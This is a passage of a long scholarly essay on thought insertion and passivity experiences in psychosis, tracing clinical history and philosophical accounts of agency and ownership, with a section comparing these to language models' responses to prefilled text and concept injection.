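# Thought Insertion, Passivity Experiences and the Sense of Agency over One's Own Words

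## Inserted thoughts, controlled actions and supplied words

Thought insertion is a symptom of psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with what everyone around them takes to be real. People with the symptom report that some of the thoughts in their minds belong to somebody else, who put them there. In his 1992 book on schizophrenia, the neuropsychologist C. D. Frith quoted a patient who had thoughts such as "Kill God" and attributed them to "this chap, Chris". "It is just like my mind working," the patient said, "but it isn't." A 1970 paper by the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor describes a patient who looks out of a window and thinks that the garden looks nice and the grass looks cool. Then the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, come in and leave no room for any others. "He treats my mind like a screen," the patient explained, and described Andrews flashing thoughts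 onto it like a picture.

The content of such a thought need not be strange. *I Me Mine*, a philosophical paper on self-awareness, describes a third patient alongside Mellor's. She said that her own thoughts "might say the same thing" as the foreign ones, but that "the feeling isn't the same". She was therefore telling them apart by something other than the words. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about what it was, because the answer bears on how people recognise a thought, a movement or a sentence as their own. Since 2025 researchers have studied a related question in language models by writing words into a model's reply, or altering its internal activity, and then asking the model whether it meant the result.

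### Neighbouring symptoms

Several other symptoms resemble thought insertion closely enough that a clinician has to ask careful questions to tell them apart. In thought withdrawal, patients report that someone is taking thoughts out of their minds. In thought broadcasting, they report that their thoughts leak out and other people can get at them. *The content of delusions in a sample of South African Xhosa people*, a study of 200 patients with schizophrenia, describes a 26-year-old man who believed that people could see and hear his thoughts. Humpston and Broome point out in *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion* that the thoughts in both cases, however distressing, remain the patient's own, whereas in insertion the thought itself is foreign.

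Something similar happens with movement. One of Mellor's patients said of writing, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." In *Touching on the cause of delusions*, the neuroscientist Blakemore (2003) quotes the remark as an example of a delusion of control, in which people attribute their own actions, even ones as ordinary as combing their hair, to an outside source.

Some patients report outside control of their thinking as well. In 1997 the psychiatrist Sean Spence and his colleagues described a man who said that "great forces" were at work against his thinking, but that the thoughts were still his. Psychiatrists call this influenced or made thinking, and they group it with controlled movements, feelings and impulses as passivity experiences. It differs only slightly from thought insertion. An influenced patient reports thinking the thought under somebody else's pressure,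 while a patient with thought insertion reports finding another person's thought already there, without having done any thinking himself.

Patients who hear voices take themselves to be listening to someone, whereas patients with inserted thoughts, as *Fractured Phenomenologies* describes them, feel that they are entertaining another person's thoughts from the inside. The two often occur together. The same paper cites Nayani and David's 1996 survey of 100 patients who heard voices, 46 of whom also reported thought insertion. That figure can't serve as a rate for patients in general, since everyone in the sample heard voices. The distinction was also not clear for all of them, as patients who heard their voices as coming from outside the head tended to describe their inserted thoughts as unpleasant voices inside it.

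People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive thoughts that are unwanted and often horrifying. A new parent with the disorder, for example, may repeatedly picture dropping the baby. Sufferers typically fight these thoughts but do not doubt that the thoughts are their own, which is part of the horror. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers remarked that patients with inserted thoughts, by contrast, do not oppose them. Healthy people also have unintended thoughts all day, such as a tune or a forgotten errand, and hardly ever attribute them to someone else. Unintended thoughts are therefore too common for the lack of intention alone to explain thought insertion.

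### From mental automatism to the first-rank symptoms

Reports of this kind are older than the terms for them. James Tilly Matthews, a patient whose case John Haslam published in London in 1810, believed that a gang was working on him with a machine called an air loom, which could make ideas or steal them. Victor Kandinsky, a Russian psychiatrist, described involuntary mental phenomena from his own psychotic episodes in a book on "pseudohallucinations" that his wife published in 1890, after his death. In France, from 1909 onwards, Gaëtan de Clérambault developed a similar idea, which he called "mental automatism". He divided it into three forms that could occur together: bodily sensations that the patient blames on an outside influence, movements that somebody else seems to control, and disturbances in the flow of thoughts and words. Psychiatrists in Russia, Germany and France still use the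 name Kandinsky–Clérambault syndrome, though it is rare among English-speaking psychiatrists.

In his *General Psychopathology*, Jaspers drew the distinction that matters most for the later debate. He separated thoughts that patients describe as "made", which somebody forces on them, from "implanted" thoughts, which come "like an inspiration from elsewhere" without anyone forcing or speaking them. Psychiatrists now call the second group thought insertion. But Jaspers's wording is ambiguous, because he also wrote that patients with made thoughts feel that an outside agent is doing the thinking, which sounds like insertion to a modern reader.

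Kurt Schneider turned these observations into a diagnostic tool, a list of eleven "first-rank symptoms" that he took to point strongly to schizophrenia in a patient without a brain disease. The list included thought insertion, withdrawal and broadcasting, along with made feelings, impulses and acts and certain kinds of heard voices. Most of the symptoms involve a disturbance of the self, which Schneider described as the feeling that what one is and does is under the direct influence of others. *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* cites the psychiatrist John Cutting, who counts seven of the eleven symptoms in this group.

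In 2003 Simon Mullins and Sean Spence reviewed the literature on thought insertion to see whether writers meant the same thing by the term. They read 36 papers and 14 books, all in English, which is a limitation because much of the founding work is in German. The narrow definition, in which the patient experiences a thought as intruding on the self and as belonging to someone else, held up well. Clinicians who use it tend to agree on which patients have the symptom. Related terms were used less consistently. In 1967 Frank Fish used "thought alienation" to mean thinking under outside control, but in 1971 Taylor and Heiser used "alienation" for thought insertion itself. Mullins and Spence advise dropping the term.

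They also concluded that the symptom is not specific to schizophrenia. This mattered because under ICD-10, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual at the time, a month of thought insertion was enough by itself for the diagnosis if no brain disease or mood disorder accounted for it. Their main evidence came from a 1999 study in which Peralta and Cuesta applied definitions close to Mellor's across the psychoses. Thought insertion occurred in 19% of patients with schizophrenia (Mellor had found 19.7%), but also in 7.2% of those with mood disorders, 8% of those with brief reactive psychoses and 6% of those with atypical ones. Thought insertion still separates schizophrenia from mood disorders better than made thoughts do. Those occurred in 35.8% of patients with schizophrenia and 27.7% of those with mood disorders, a much smaller relative difference.

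The later manuals, ICD-11 and DSM-5, give first-rank symptoms less weight, but the argument has continued. Some recent work finds the symptoms more common in schizophrenia, while other work finds them of practically no clinical use. Humpston and Broome suggest accepting the first result without treating the symptoms as specific to schizophrenia. The two findings are compatible, because a symptom can be more frequent in one illness and still be a poor guide to which illness a given patient has.

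Comparing rates between studies is also risky because they may classify the same experience differently. In the Xhosa sample, 118 of the 200 patients (59%) reported that an outside person or force controlled their thoughts. One was a 30-year-old woman who said that the *amafufunyana*, possessing spirits, had inserted her thoughts, that all her thoughts were theirs, and that they controlled her. She has thought insertion on the narrow definition, but the researchers classified her experience as thought control. Her case also shows how much the supposed culprit varies with time and place (spirits for her, a television presenter for Mellor's patient, a loom for Matthews), while the complaint stays much the same.

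### Agency, ownership and the question of whose thought it is

Someone who walks across a room and someone who is shoved across it both feel their own bodies moving, but only the walker has the sense of having done it. Philosophers call the sense they share the *sense of ownership*, the sense that a movement or thought is happening to oneself or belongs to oneself, whether or not one produced it. The walker also has a *sense of agency*, the sense of being the one who produces or controls the movement or thought.

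The philosopher Gallagher, in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, introduced the terms "sense of agency" and "sense of ownership" to a wide readership in cognitive science. He applied them to schizophrenia, where he holds that the sense of agency may break down. De Haan and de Bruin, discussing his view, observe that the two senses are so closely bound up in ordinary willed action that people rarely notice they are distinct. A person can have one without the other in involuntary movements and, on Gallagher's account, in unbidden thoughts and thought insertion.

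Mullins and Spence write that in thought insertion the *ownership* of the thought is alien, while Gallagher holds that the patient keeps the sense of ownership and loses the sense of agency. The apparent contradiction is partly due to different uses of the word "ownership". The psychiatrists are recording what patients say, which is that the thought is someone else's. Gallagher means that the patient still finds the thought in his own mind and nowhere else. Philosophers who have written about the symptom disagree about whether the two views differ in more than wording.

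Philosophers in particular find the symptom troubling because people ordinarily seem unable to be mistaken about whose thoughts they are aware of. After a car crash, a passenger might see a broken arm in the tangle of bodies and say "my arm is broken" when the arm is his neighbour's. He is right that an arm is broken but wrong about whose it is. If he feels a pain and says "I am in pain", he may be wrong about its cause or where the injury is, but he can't be right that he feels a pain and wrong about who is feeling it. Sydney Shoemaker, developing an idea of Wittgenstein's, named this feature *immunity to error through misidentification*. Thoughts seem to have it too. A person who notices herself thinking that the grass looks cool does not check whether she is the thinker.

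Mellor's patient appears to do that, and to get the answer wrong. He is not strictly a counterexample, because the immunity applies to the judgement "I am thinking this", which he refuses to make. His mistake is to deny that a thought is his when it is. But his case weakens the usual explanation of the immunity, which is that awareness of a thought from the inside already settles whose thought it is, since it doesn't settle this for him. One way out is to separate the question of whose mind a thought occurs in, which the patient answers correctly, from the question of who is thinking it.

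### How a chat model produces text

A chat model is a language model, a large neural network, that companies have trained to hold conversations. It handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a row of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, then its probability is

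*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the distribution flatter when it is high and more peaked when it is low. A program then makes a random draw from this distribution, adds the chosen token to the row and runs the network again on the longer row. After "the garden looks", to invent some figures, "nice" might have a probability of 0.5 and "electrical" one of 0.0001. The *surprise* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so in base 2 "nice" carries a surprise of 1 bit and "electrical" about 13. *Entropy* is the average surprise to expect from a distribution, a measure of how spread out it is.

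A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The software around the model determines what goes into that sequence, so a developer can write the opening words of the model's turn for it to continue, or insert an entire earlier reply that the model never gave. Such text is a *prefill*. Developers mostly use prefills for ordinary reasons, such as starting a reply with a curly bracket to get machine-readable data. Researchers call text that the model itself generated in its present setting *on-policy*, and text from any other source *off-policy*.

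Tokens carry no label showing whether the model sampled them or someone typed them. In the standard design, the network's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token, depend only on the tokens so far. The same sentence in the same context therefore produces the same activations, apart from rounding, whoever wrote it. A prefill can be detectable when it fits poorly with what the model would have written. Words the model didn't generate often have low probability under the model or clash with the rest of the conversation. A prefill that matches, word for word, what the model would have sampled leaves no trace.

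*Concept injection* changes a model's activations directly. In a common version, researchers record the activations while the model processes text about a concept, such as the ocean, and subtract the average activations for text about other things. The difference is a pattern *v* that represents the concept. While the model works on something unrelated, they replace its activations *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, and then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual.

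### Produced or supplied, accepted or disowned

Human and machine cases can both be classified by where the words or thoughts came from and what the speaker does with them. For a model, accepting a prefill means producing output that treats the supplied words as its own, for example by giving a reason for them, while disowning or rejecting it means producing output to the effect that it did not write them.

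| | Accepted as one's own | Disowned |
|---|---|---|
| **Produced by the speaker** | Ordinary speech and thought | Thought insertion |
| **Supplied by someone else** | A model that accepts a prefill | A model that rejects a prefill |

The patient and the model in the right-hand column might use nearly identical words, since both are saying "that wasn't mine". Yet the patient is mistaken about the origin of the thought, because Chris sent nothing and "Kill God" came from the patient's own brain. The model is correct, because somebody did type the words into its turn. A model that rejects a prefill has therefore identified the source correctly and is not showing a machine version of the symptom. The nearest machine version would be a model that disowned a sentence it had just generated itself.

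This means researchers have to test models on sentences they produced (the top row of the table) as well as sentences supplied to them (the bottom row). A model that disowned everything would be right about every prefill and wrong about every sentence of its own. Disowning 90 of 100 supplied sentences would be impressive if the model disowned only 5 of 100 sentences it had produced, but close to worthless if it disowned 85 of them.

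The table also uses "produced" in a minimal sense, in which a model produces a word if the word was sampled from the model's own distribution. It is harder to say whether this is enough for agency than whether it is enough for authorship in a log file.

Concept injection fits the table badly, and the clinical distinctions help to explain why. With a prefill, another party really does place finished words in the model's own stream, as patients with thought insertion believe has happened to them. Injection is closer to influenced thinking, because someone interferes with the process while it continues. The model still produces the words from its own distribution, but someone else has shifted that distribution.

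## Inserted thoughts as owned but not authored

A thought seems to belong to a person just because it is in that person's mind, whereas a laptop on someone's desk may belong to a colleague. Patients with inserted thoughts agree that the thoughts are in their minds but deny that the thoughts are theirs. Frith's patient said that the thought "Kill God" was in "my mind" but that it was Chris's thought. In *Fractured Phenomenologies*, Peter Langland-Hassan calls this the puzzle of extraneity. He says a solution has to explain why the patient does not feel responsible for the thought and why he then takes the further step of crediting it to another person.

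From the 1990s onwards, many philosophers answered by distinguishing two senses of "mine". A thought can be a person's own because it occurs in his mind or because he produced it. On this view, which Wilkinson and Alderson-Day (2015) call the standard account in *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis*, a patient with an inserted thought keeps the sense of ownership but loses the sense of agency. When he says "They're his thoughts", he is talking about who produced them, so he doesn't contradict himself by adding that they are in his own mind.

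In *The Ownership of Thoughts*, Campbell (2002) approached the distinction through the immunity to error that Shoemaker had described. He accepted that people generally do not mistake whose thoughts they are aware of, and asked why. He also argued that the ordinary notion of owning a thought has two strands. In a response, *On What There Really Is to Our Notion of Ownership*, Coliva (2002) spelled out one reading of this claim, on which someone owns a thought if and only if she is introspectively aware of it and also formed it, and the two conditions are independent.

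That definition has the odd consequence that an inserted thought could belong to nobody. Suppose the delusion were true and Chris really had formed "Kill God". The patient would not own the thought, because he would be aware of it without having formed it. Chris would have formed it, but he would not own it either unless he were also aware of it by introspection. Patients, however, say the thought is Chris's, which suggests that when one person is aware of a thought and another formed it, they take it to belong to the person who formed it.

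Campbell had earlier proposed that thought insertion might be a counterexample to immunity to error through misidentification. Gallagher left that question open but thought the proposal could be useful to neuroscience, because whichever mechanism fails when a patient disowns a thought is probably one of those that keep other people from making the same mistake.

### Feeling and judgement

While a man is being shoved across a room, he has a sense of ownership of the movement without a sense of agency. Philosophers call this experience *pre-reflective* because he has it before he thinks about it. A moment later, he can also judge that he was the one who moved but that he didn't cause the movement. Gallagher (2016), in *Agency and Ownership in the Case of Thought Insertion*, uses "sense" for the feelings and "attribution" for the later judgements, so ownership and agency each have a sense and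 an attribution.

| | Felt while it happens | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Being the one who moves, or whose thought stream this is | "It was I who moved" |
| **Agency** | Being the one who starts or controls it | "I did that" |

Any of the four can fail. Felt agency is missing in the shove, and Gallagher thinks it is also missing in delusions of control. In *Agency and Anxiety*, Gallagher and Trigg (2016) quote a patient who believed that a computer in his brain was turning him left and right, "as if I were being steered around". He never doubts that he is the one turning. Gallagher and Trigg think felt ownership can weaken too. For example, people with agoraphobia may, when anxious, experience the body as both their own and not their own.

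Judgements can be wrong even when the feelings are accurate or absent. In some experiments, a person who gets no normal sense of position from his arm watches a video of somebody else's arm. He may say "I am moving my arm to the left" because he sees that arm move left. Gallagher uses the case to show how a person can misidentify himself when he has to rely on observation.

Gallagher argues that thought insertion begins with a disturbance in felt agency. He thinks a judgement of agency may often just report a feeling, as when someone wonders whether he did something and finds that he already experienced himself doing it. If the feeling was missing, "I didn't think that" accurately reports the patient's experience and need not result from bad reasoning. Gallagher originally linked the missing feeling to Frith's model of how the brain monitors movement, but in *Neurocognitive models of schizophrenia*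 (2004) he argued that this model could not explain inserted thoughts.

Some philosophers doubt that there are any such feelings. José Luis Bermúdez holds that the sense of ownership is a product of judgement and that nobody has shown it to be a separate part of bodily experience. Gallagher and Trigg reply that they never claimed it was separate. On their view, feeling one's arm move from the inside already includes feeling that the arm is one's own.

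Gallagher argues that without a feeling of agency, people would learn what they had done only afterwards, by inference from the evidence of their bodies, and would have to learn about their own deliberations in the same way. But a woman who intends to cross the room may know what she is doing because she intends it, without any special feeling or inference. Gallagher's argument shows that people have some direct knowledge of what they do, though it is less clear that this knowledge has to be a feeling that could be absent.

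The two levels also influence each other. Gallagher and Trigg compare a person who decides in advance to buy a car the following week with one who ends up in the dealership because he spotted a red Mustang. The impulsive buyer may feel a little out of control, and more so if he remembers that he had resolved to use less fossil fuel. They conclude that felt agency depends on several things, including prior planning, control of the body, attention to what the action is achieving, and later judgement of the action. Felt agency can therefore be partly lost, which matters for the defence of the view.

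### Thoughts that do not fit the thinker

In *When Self-Consciousness Breaks* (2003; first published 2000), Stephens and Graham argue that the error lies in the person's judgement. They treat inserted thoughts and heard voices together, as cases in which someone is directly aware of an episode in her own mind but takes it to be somebody else's. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, they owed part of this account to Hoffman, who had explained voices as verbal imagery that the person did not intend. Hoffman held that the voice sounds foreign because the person already takes the thought to be foreign. Stephens and Graham kept that order of events, but objected that Hoffman's account was circular in explaining what made imagery unintended, and that it could not cover inserted thoughts, which need not sound like anything.

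On Stephens and Graham's account, people keep track of what they think, and a thought seems to be a person's own doing when it is "explicable in terms of his conception of what he believes and desires". A thirsty woman is not surprised to find herself thinking of water. A devout man who finds himself thinking "Kill God" sees nothing in himself that would explain the thought, so it does not seem to be his doing. He attributes it to another person, rather than to no one, because of its "apparent intelligence". The thought is meaningful and seems to have a purpose, so he concludes that somebody must have thought it, and that since he did not, someone else did. Langland-Hassan compares this to the argument from design, in which people infer a maker from the orderliness of the world.

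The account explains why so many inserted thoughts are hostile or accusing, and it does so without positing an initial unusual feeling. It has trouble with friendly ones. Stephens and Graham themselves discuss a young woman who regularly heard her dead father and grandmother and found them helpful when buying a car. They suggest that different cases may need different explanations of why the thoughts seem inexplicable to the person. *Fractured Phenomenologies* calls this a blank cheque, because a theory that can change its explanation for each patient can account for any patient.

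Langland-Hassan's other objection is better. Before falling ill, few people believe that a stranger can put thoughts into their heads, so the idea that Chris is doing so fits a patient's picture of himself very badly. By the theory's rule, he should disown that idea first, but he accepts it as his own belief and disowns "Kill God" instead. Stephens and Graham could answer that the belief becomes part of his self-image once he has it, but that does not explain why he accepted it when it did not yet fit.

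Gallagher and Trigg add that people constantly notice they have thought or done something out of character. They usually conclude that they made a mistake or are less consistent than they supposed, and they do not conclude that somebody else did it.

The patient who said that her own thoughts "might say the same thing" as the foreign ones is also hard to explain on this account. If the content is the same, testing whether it suits her beliefs and desires should normally give the same result both times. A defender could rightly reply that a sentence may suit one moment and not another, but she attributed the difference to the feeling. Her report favours Gallagher's version, in which something is wrong with the experience before she assesses the thought's content.

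### Songs, stray thoughts and obsessions

Whichever version is right, it has to deal with the stuck songs and sudden memories that come to everyone unbidden. As the standard account describes them, they resemble inserted thoughts, since they occur in a person's mind without his feeling that he is producing them, yet he does not attribute them to anyone else. Gallagher cannot easily reject the comparison because, as de Haan and de Bruin note, he too holds that unbidden thoughts lack the sense of agency. If losing that sense were enough to make a thought seem like another person's, nearly everyone would experience thought insertion.

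Maiese presents Stephens and Graham's view of the sense of agency as one on which thinking normally comes with a sense of effort and deliberate choice. *Fractured Phenomenologies* contains the obvious reply, that people may feel something like this when they solve a hard problem but have no such feeling for most of the day. Since so many ordinary thoughts come without a sense of effort, its absence can't explain why a patient disowns only a few. A fainter feeling might accompany all ordinary thinking, but a defender of this idea would have to say what the feeling is, and why it is present when a song is stuck in someone's head but absent from an inserted thought. Campbell (2023), in *Mental agency and rational subjectivity* (not the Campbell of the two strands), finds a dilemma in appeals to mental agency across three debates, including the one about thought insertion.

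Defenders might reply that the loss is only partial in everyday cases, which Gallagher and Trigg's list of ingredients allows. Someone with a song stuck in his head can't control when it plays, but he can hum along or try to drive it out with another tune. This reply is harder to defend for obsessions. A parent who for months cannot stop picturing the baby falling has lost about as much control as anyone can, and still regards the picture as her own. If the missing ingredient is something other than control, defenders need to identify it before anyone can test the reply.

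Another reply is that inserted thoughts involve something more than a missing sense of agency. A hiccup and a shove both move the body without the person's doing it, but only the shove feels like somebody else's act. Alexandre Billon and Uriah Kriegel suggest that patients likewise have a positive experience of alienness, which they report by saying that someone else makes their thoughts. Gallagher and Trigg accept that such an experience may accompany the loss of agency. They mention two possible causes, a failure to combine sensory signals with the brain's signals about its own commands and a fault in whatever normally separates self from other. They also point to patients who describe thoughts entering the head at a particular spot on the skull, which resembles being shoved much more than having a song stuck in one's head does.

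This reply classifies the cases correctly, but it changes the theory. Alienness now distinguishes inserted thoughts from stray ones, and lost agency is at most a condition for alienness. The reply can also look like a redescription of the symptom, because patients already report that the thoughts seem alien. It explains the symptom only if researchers can identify what causes the feeling of alienness and detect that cause without asking patients whether their thoughts seem alien.

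A third reply is that the difference lies in how the person interprets the experience. Stephens and Graham can explain the song this way, because they hold that people infer another mind behind thoughts that seem to need an active intelligence, and a song in the head only repeats something the person once heard. Most memories are repetitions too. Stray thoughts are often new, but people can usually trace them to a worry or wish. The parent's obsession is again the hard case, because it is a detailed and horrifying scene that clashes with everything she wants, and their account implies that she should attribute it to someone else.

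*Two-factor* theories of delusion would explain her differently. On these theories, a patient first has an anomalous experience, caused by some fault in the brain, and then adopts an explanation of it that he keeps despite the evidence against it. The parent has a disturbing experience but doesn't form such a belief. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a patient disowns only some of his thoughts. If his way of explaining odd experiences were at fault in general, he ought to blame Chris for his stuck songs as well. Gallagher calls this the problem of specificity, and it arises just as much for theories that rely only on a broken monitoring mechanism. Something has to mark out particular thoughts before the patient starts explaining them. An added feeling of alienness could do that, so two-factor theories seem to need this feeling as well as the further step of attribution.

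### What the standard view predicts

If the standard view is right, a patient who disowns a thought has already lost the feeling of producing it but still finds it in his own mind. The well-known reports fit the second part, the claim about ownership. Mellor's patient says that Andrews treats "my mind" like a screen, so he does not doubt that the thoughts appear in his own mind.

They are much weaker evidence that the loss of agency comes first, because a patient describing an episode afterwards cannot easily show which part came first. A better test would follow people from before thought insertion appears, to see whether they complain of losing control over their thinking before they complain that some thoughts are not their own. The man who told Spence that "great forces" were at work against his thinking, though the thoughts were still his, might have been at that earlier stage. His case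 would support the view if patients like him tended to develop thought insertion later, but would give it little support if the two symptoms came and went independently.

A patient who felt himself producing a thought but insisted it was someone else's would be evidence against the view. So would one who was aware of a thought in the usual way but denied that it was in his mind. Critics such as Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome argue that patients do lose ownership, in a more demanding sense that requires a person to acknowledge a thought as his own. Gallagher (2015), in *Relations Between Agency and Ownership in the Case of Schizophrenic Thought Insertion*, replies that this demanding kind of ownership itself depends on the sense of agency, so the problem would still begin with agency. His reply is consistent with what patients say, but it makes the view harder to refute. If every disowned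 thought can count as a consequence of lost agency, the fact that patients disown thoughts no longer tests the theory, and the evidence has to come from the order in which patients lose agency and ownership.

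## Inserted thoughts as lacking ownership, endorsement or context

"Sometimes, I get thoughts about death that are not my own thoughts," said one patient, who could not work out whose they were or who was giving them to her. Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi quoted her in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia* (2019), partly as a corrective to philosophers' repeated use of Mellor's and Frith's patients, who both name someone responsible. This patient disowns the thoughts without attributing them to anyone in particular, so an explanation of her case has to start with the disowning.

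Defenders of the standard view take her to mean that she does not feel herself producing the thoughts. But Spence's patient, who felt "great forces" working against his thinking, had also lost control of his thoughts, and he still called them his. If both patients lost agency, something else must explain why only she disowns any thoughts. Several philosophers have concluded that the loss of agency is not the basic problem.

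### Present in the mind without feeling like one's own

Billon (2011), in *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?*, proposes that if a patient says a thought he is having is not his, we should accept by default that it does not feel like his. Billon argues that such reports can be trusted because clinicians can reliably tell the symptom from similar ones, and some patients reason well and reject metaphorical readings of what they say. Patients with schizophrenia are also generally aware of their symptoms, even when they don't attribute them to illness. Billon also objects that, on the standard view, a patient who says "it is in me, but it isn't mine" must, oddly, mean "it is mine, but I didn't produce it".

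Taking patients' words literally seems to conflict with a principle Billon wants to keep, that a conscious thought always appears to the person having it as his own. He avoids the conflict by distinguishing two senses of "conscious". A thought is access conscious when the person notices it and can report it, and phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to have it. Ordinary thoughts are conscious in both senses. Billon hypothesizes that a patient has excellent access to an inserted thought, but that it does not seem to be his because there is nothing it is like to have it.

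He compares seeing a red apple with looking at a picture of one. Someone who sees an apple is aware of the apple and, though she hardly notices it, of having the experience. Someone looking at a picture may be aware of the apple almost as directly, but she is also aware that the picture isn't an experience of hers. An inserted thought would be like a picture inside the head, which is nearly what Mellor's patient described.

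Defenders of the standard view would answer that a thought in one's own mind must be one's own in some sense. Billon thinks "in my mind" means only that a person can access the thought without effort and can't escape it by turning their head or leaving the room. Tinnitus also meets these conditions, but people don't take the ringing in their ears for one of their thoughts.

On this account, the woman with thoughts about death described her condition exactly. Billon also holds that people can tell by introspection whether a thought is their own, but not whose it is if it isn't. He would therefore expect her to be unsure whose thoughts they are but to assume that they are somebody's, since a thought without a thinker makes little sense to anyone.

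There is little direct evidence for Billon's view. He regards heard voices as much the same phenomenon as inserted thoughts, so he expects many voices to have little sound. He cites a 1996 study by Miller in which only 10 of 50 patients said that their voices had an auditory quality. That supports a similarity between voices and inserted thoughts, but other theories imply it too. Nobody has shown that inserted thoughts lack a feel, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the patient can report the thought in detail. Frith's patient even said that it was "just like my mind working", which at face value suggests that the thought felt much like his others. Billon would presumably have to say that this remark is about where the thought seemed to be, but then he too would be reinterpreting the patient's words.

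Henriksen and colleagues reject the rule of taking patients at their word. They describe a woman who firmly denied hearing voices because she believed the voices she heard belonged to real people on the other side of the globe. Another patient denied it, saying he wasn't insane, though his main complaint was that he heard his neighbours talking about him day and night. A third immediately said no when a clinician asked whether alien thoughts were being inserted into his head, but further questions showed that he did have alien thoughts, which were simply there and hadn't come in from anywhere. Billon can reply that his rule is only a default and covers only whether a thought feels like one's own. But "mine" is at least as ambiguous as "hearing voices", and a clinician who stopped at the first answer would have got all three patients wrong.

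### Is the first-person character lost or damaged?

Henriksen and colleagues defend the principle that Billon wanted to keep, that every experience is given to the person who has it in a way that it is given to nobody else. They call this *for-me-ness*. Some philosophers have offered thought insertion as a counterexample. Lane, for instance, argues that a person can "host" a thought without owning it. Henriksen and colleagues reply using the philosopher Miri Albahari's distinction between two kinds of ownership. A person has *personal* ownership of a thought when she identifies it as her own, and *perspectival* ownership when it appears to her as it can appear to no one else. The woman with thoughts about death has only perspectival ownership of them. They appear in her mind and not in her neighbour's, which is why they trouble her.

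The basic level may still be disturbed. Some patients have to read their thoughts like subtitles to find out what they are thinking. One described the inside of his head as dark except for a spot of light, where he saw his thoughts as if on a television two metres away. Henriksen and colleagues argue that in such cases the first-person character of experience has itself changed, and that this change affects all of the patient's experience.

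They also give what they call a very simplified account of how the symptom develops. A patient first feels distant from his thoughts, and then some of them seem not to be generated by him. He becomes increasingly convinced that they are not his, and finally believes that someone or something else is generating them. The woman is already convinced that the thoughts are not hers, but she is still looking for their source.

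If patients go through these stages in order, Gallagher is right that lost agency comes before disowning, but something else comes before lost agency. So far, interview studies have found that the early, non-psychotic experiences cluster in schizophrenia and related disorders. Finding that experiences tend to occur in the same people doesn't show that one stage leads to the next in any of them.

The notion of for-me-ness also has to cover both the privacy of a thought and its warmth. Henriksen and colleagues argue that for-me-ness survives because inserted thoughts never become public like tables and chairs. By that standard, nothing in a person's mind could lack it, and it is unclear how it could be damaged, since a strange thought is still private. Inserted thoughts seem to lack the "warmth and intimacy" that William James found in people's own present thoughts, and Henriksen and colleagues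 accept that for-me-ness in schizophrenia seems to lack this too. If warmth makes a thought feel like one's own, their view is closer to Billon's than their criticism of him suggests.

### Thoughts the patient does not stand behind

According to the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions (2016), Lisa Bortolotti is among those who object that ordinary thoughts often lack a sense of agency too. One response is to look at how a person relates to a thought once he has it, rather than at how it began. In 2009 Bortolotti and Matthew Broome argued that patients typically lack both ownership and authorship of inserted thoughts, where authorship involves being able to endorse a thought and give reasons for it. A man may never have deliberated about whether his neighbour is dishonest, but if asked why he thinks so, he can mention the ladder his neighbour borrowed and never returned. The thought is his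 although he doesn't remember producing it. Frith's patient has no such reasons for "Kill God" and doesn't acknowledge the thought as his own.

In *Thought insertion and self-knowledge*, Fernández (2010) reaches a similar view from a theory of how people know what they believe. On this theory, a woman who wants to know whether she believes it is raining looks out of the window rather than searching her mind for the belief. The wet street gives her grounds for believing that it is raining and also for believing that she believes it. Because she can see this evidence, she feels some pressure to accept that it is raining. Fernández proposes that a patient with an inserted thought has a belief without feeling this pressure. The patient does not feel committed to the belief, so he does not count it as his.

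"Kill God" fits this account badly, because it is an order and nobody can hold an order to be true. The woman's thoughts about death might be beliefs, but they might also be images, or only the word. Fernández could widen commitment to include desires, so that Frith's patient is someone who has no desire to kill God. That would deal with commands but not with images, since a picture of a coffin contains nothing to agree with or want. Even where the thought is a statement, some philosophers who share much of Fernández's diagnosis doubt that the patient believes it. It is hard to say why the thought counts as a belief if he is not committed to its truth.

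Obsessions are a more serious problem. The parent who keeps picturing the baby falling rejects the thought entirely but still regards it as hers. Billon cites research in which about 90% of people had experienced unwanted intrusive thoughts similar in content to obsessions. People recovering from obsessive-compulsive disorder still have the thoughts and regard them as their own, but they stop believing that the thoughts reveal what they are really like. People therefore own many thoughts they don't endorse, whether or not they are ill.

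Bortolotti and Broome can answer this because they hold that the patient lacks both ownership and authorship of the thought, while the parent lacks only authorship. But then the patient differs from the parent in lacking ownership, not in failing to endorse the thought. If lacking ownership means that the patient doesn't acknowledge the thought as his, this explanation restates the symptom.

A person can also endorse a thought without being its author. In a post on Imperfect Cognitions (2015), Vosgerau and Voss discuss "communicated thoughts", which a person has because she understood what somebody else said. Suppose a guard tells a traveller that her train is cancelled. She believes it and could defend it, yet she would say that the thought came from the guard. Vosgerau and Voss conclude that neither a thought's content nor the mechanism that produced it determines who its author is. They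 think several factors, including social ones, jointly determine authorship, though they admit they have no full account of how.

One patient mentioned by Henriksen and colleagues believed that his alien thoughts were "solemn thoughts" from God. That belief would ordinarily give him good reason to accept them. If he did, he endorsed thoughts that he disowned, which neither Fernández nor Bortolotti and Broome can easily allow for.

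### Thoughts that come from nowhere

Martin and Pacherie (2013), in *Out of nowhere*, agree with Billon that inserted thoughts lack a sense of ownership, but they attribute this to a problem in how the mind connects a thought with its causes. They first reject the argument that anyone who is aware of a thought from the inside must experience it as their own. In thought broadcasting, patients feel their thoughts escaping from their heads and still call them theirs. A thought can therefore seem to be one's own without seeming to be inside one's mind, so the reverse may also be possible.

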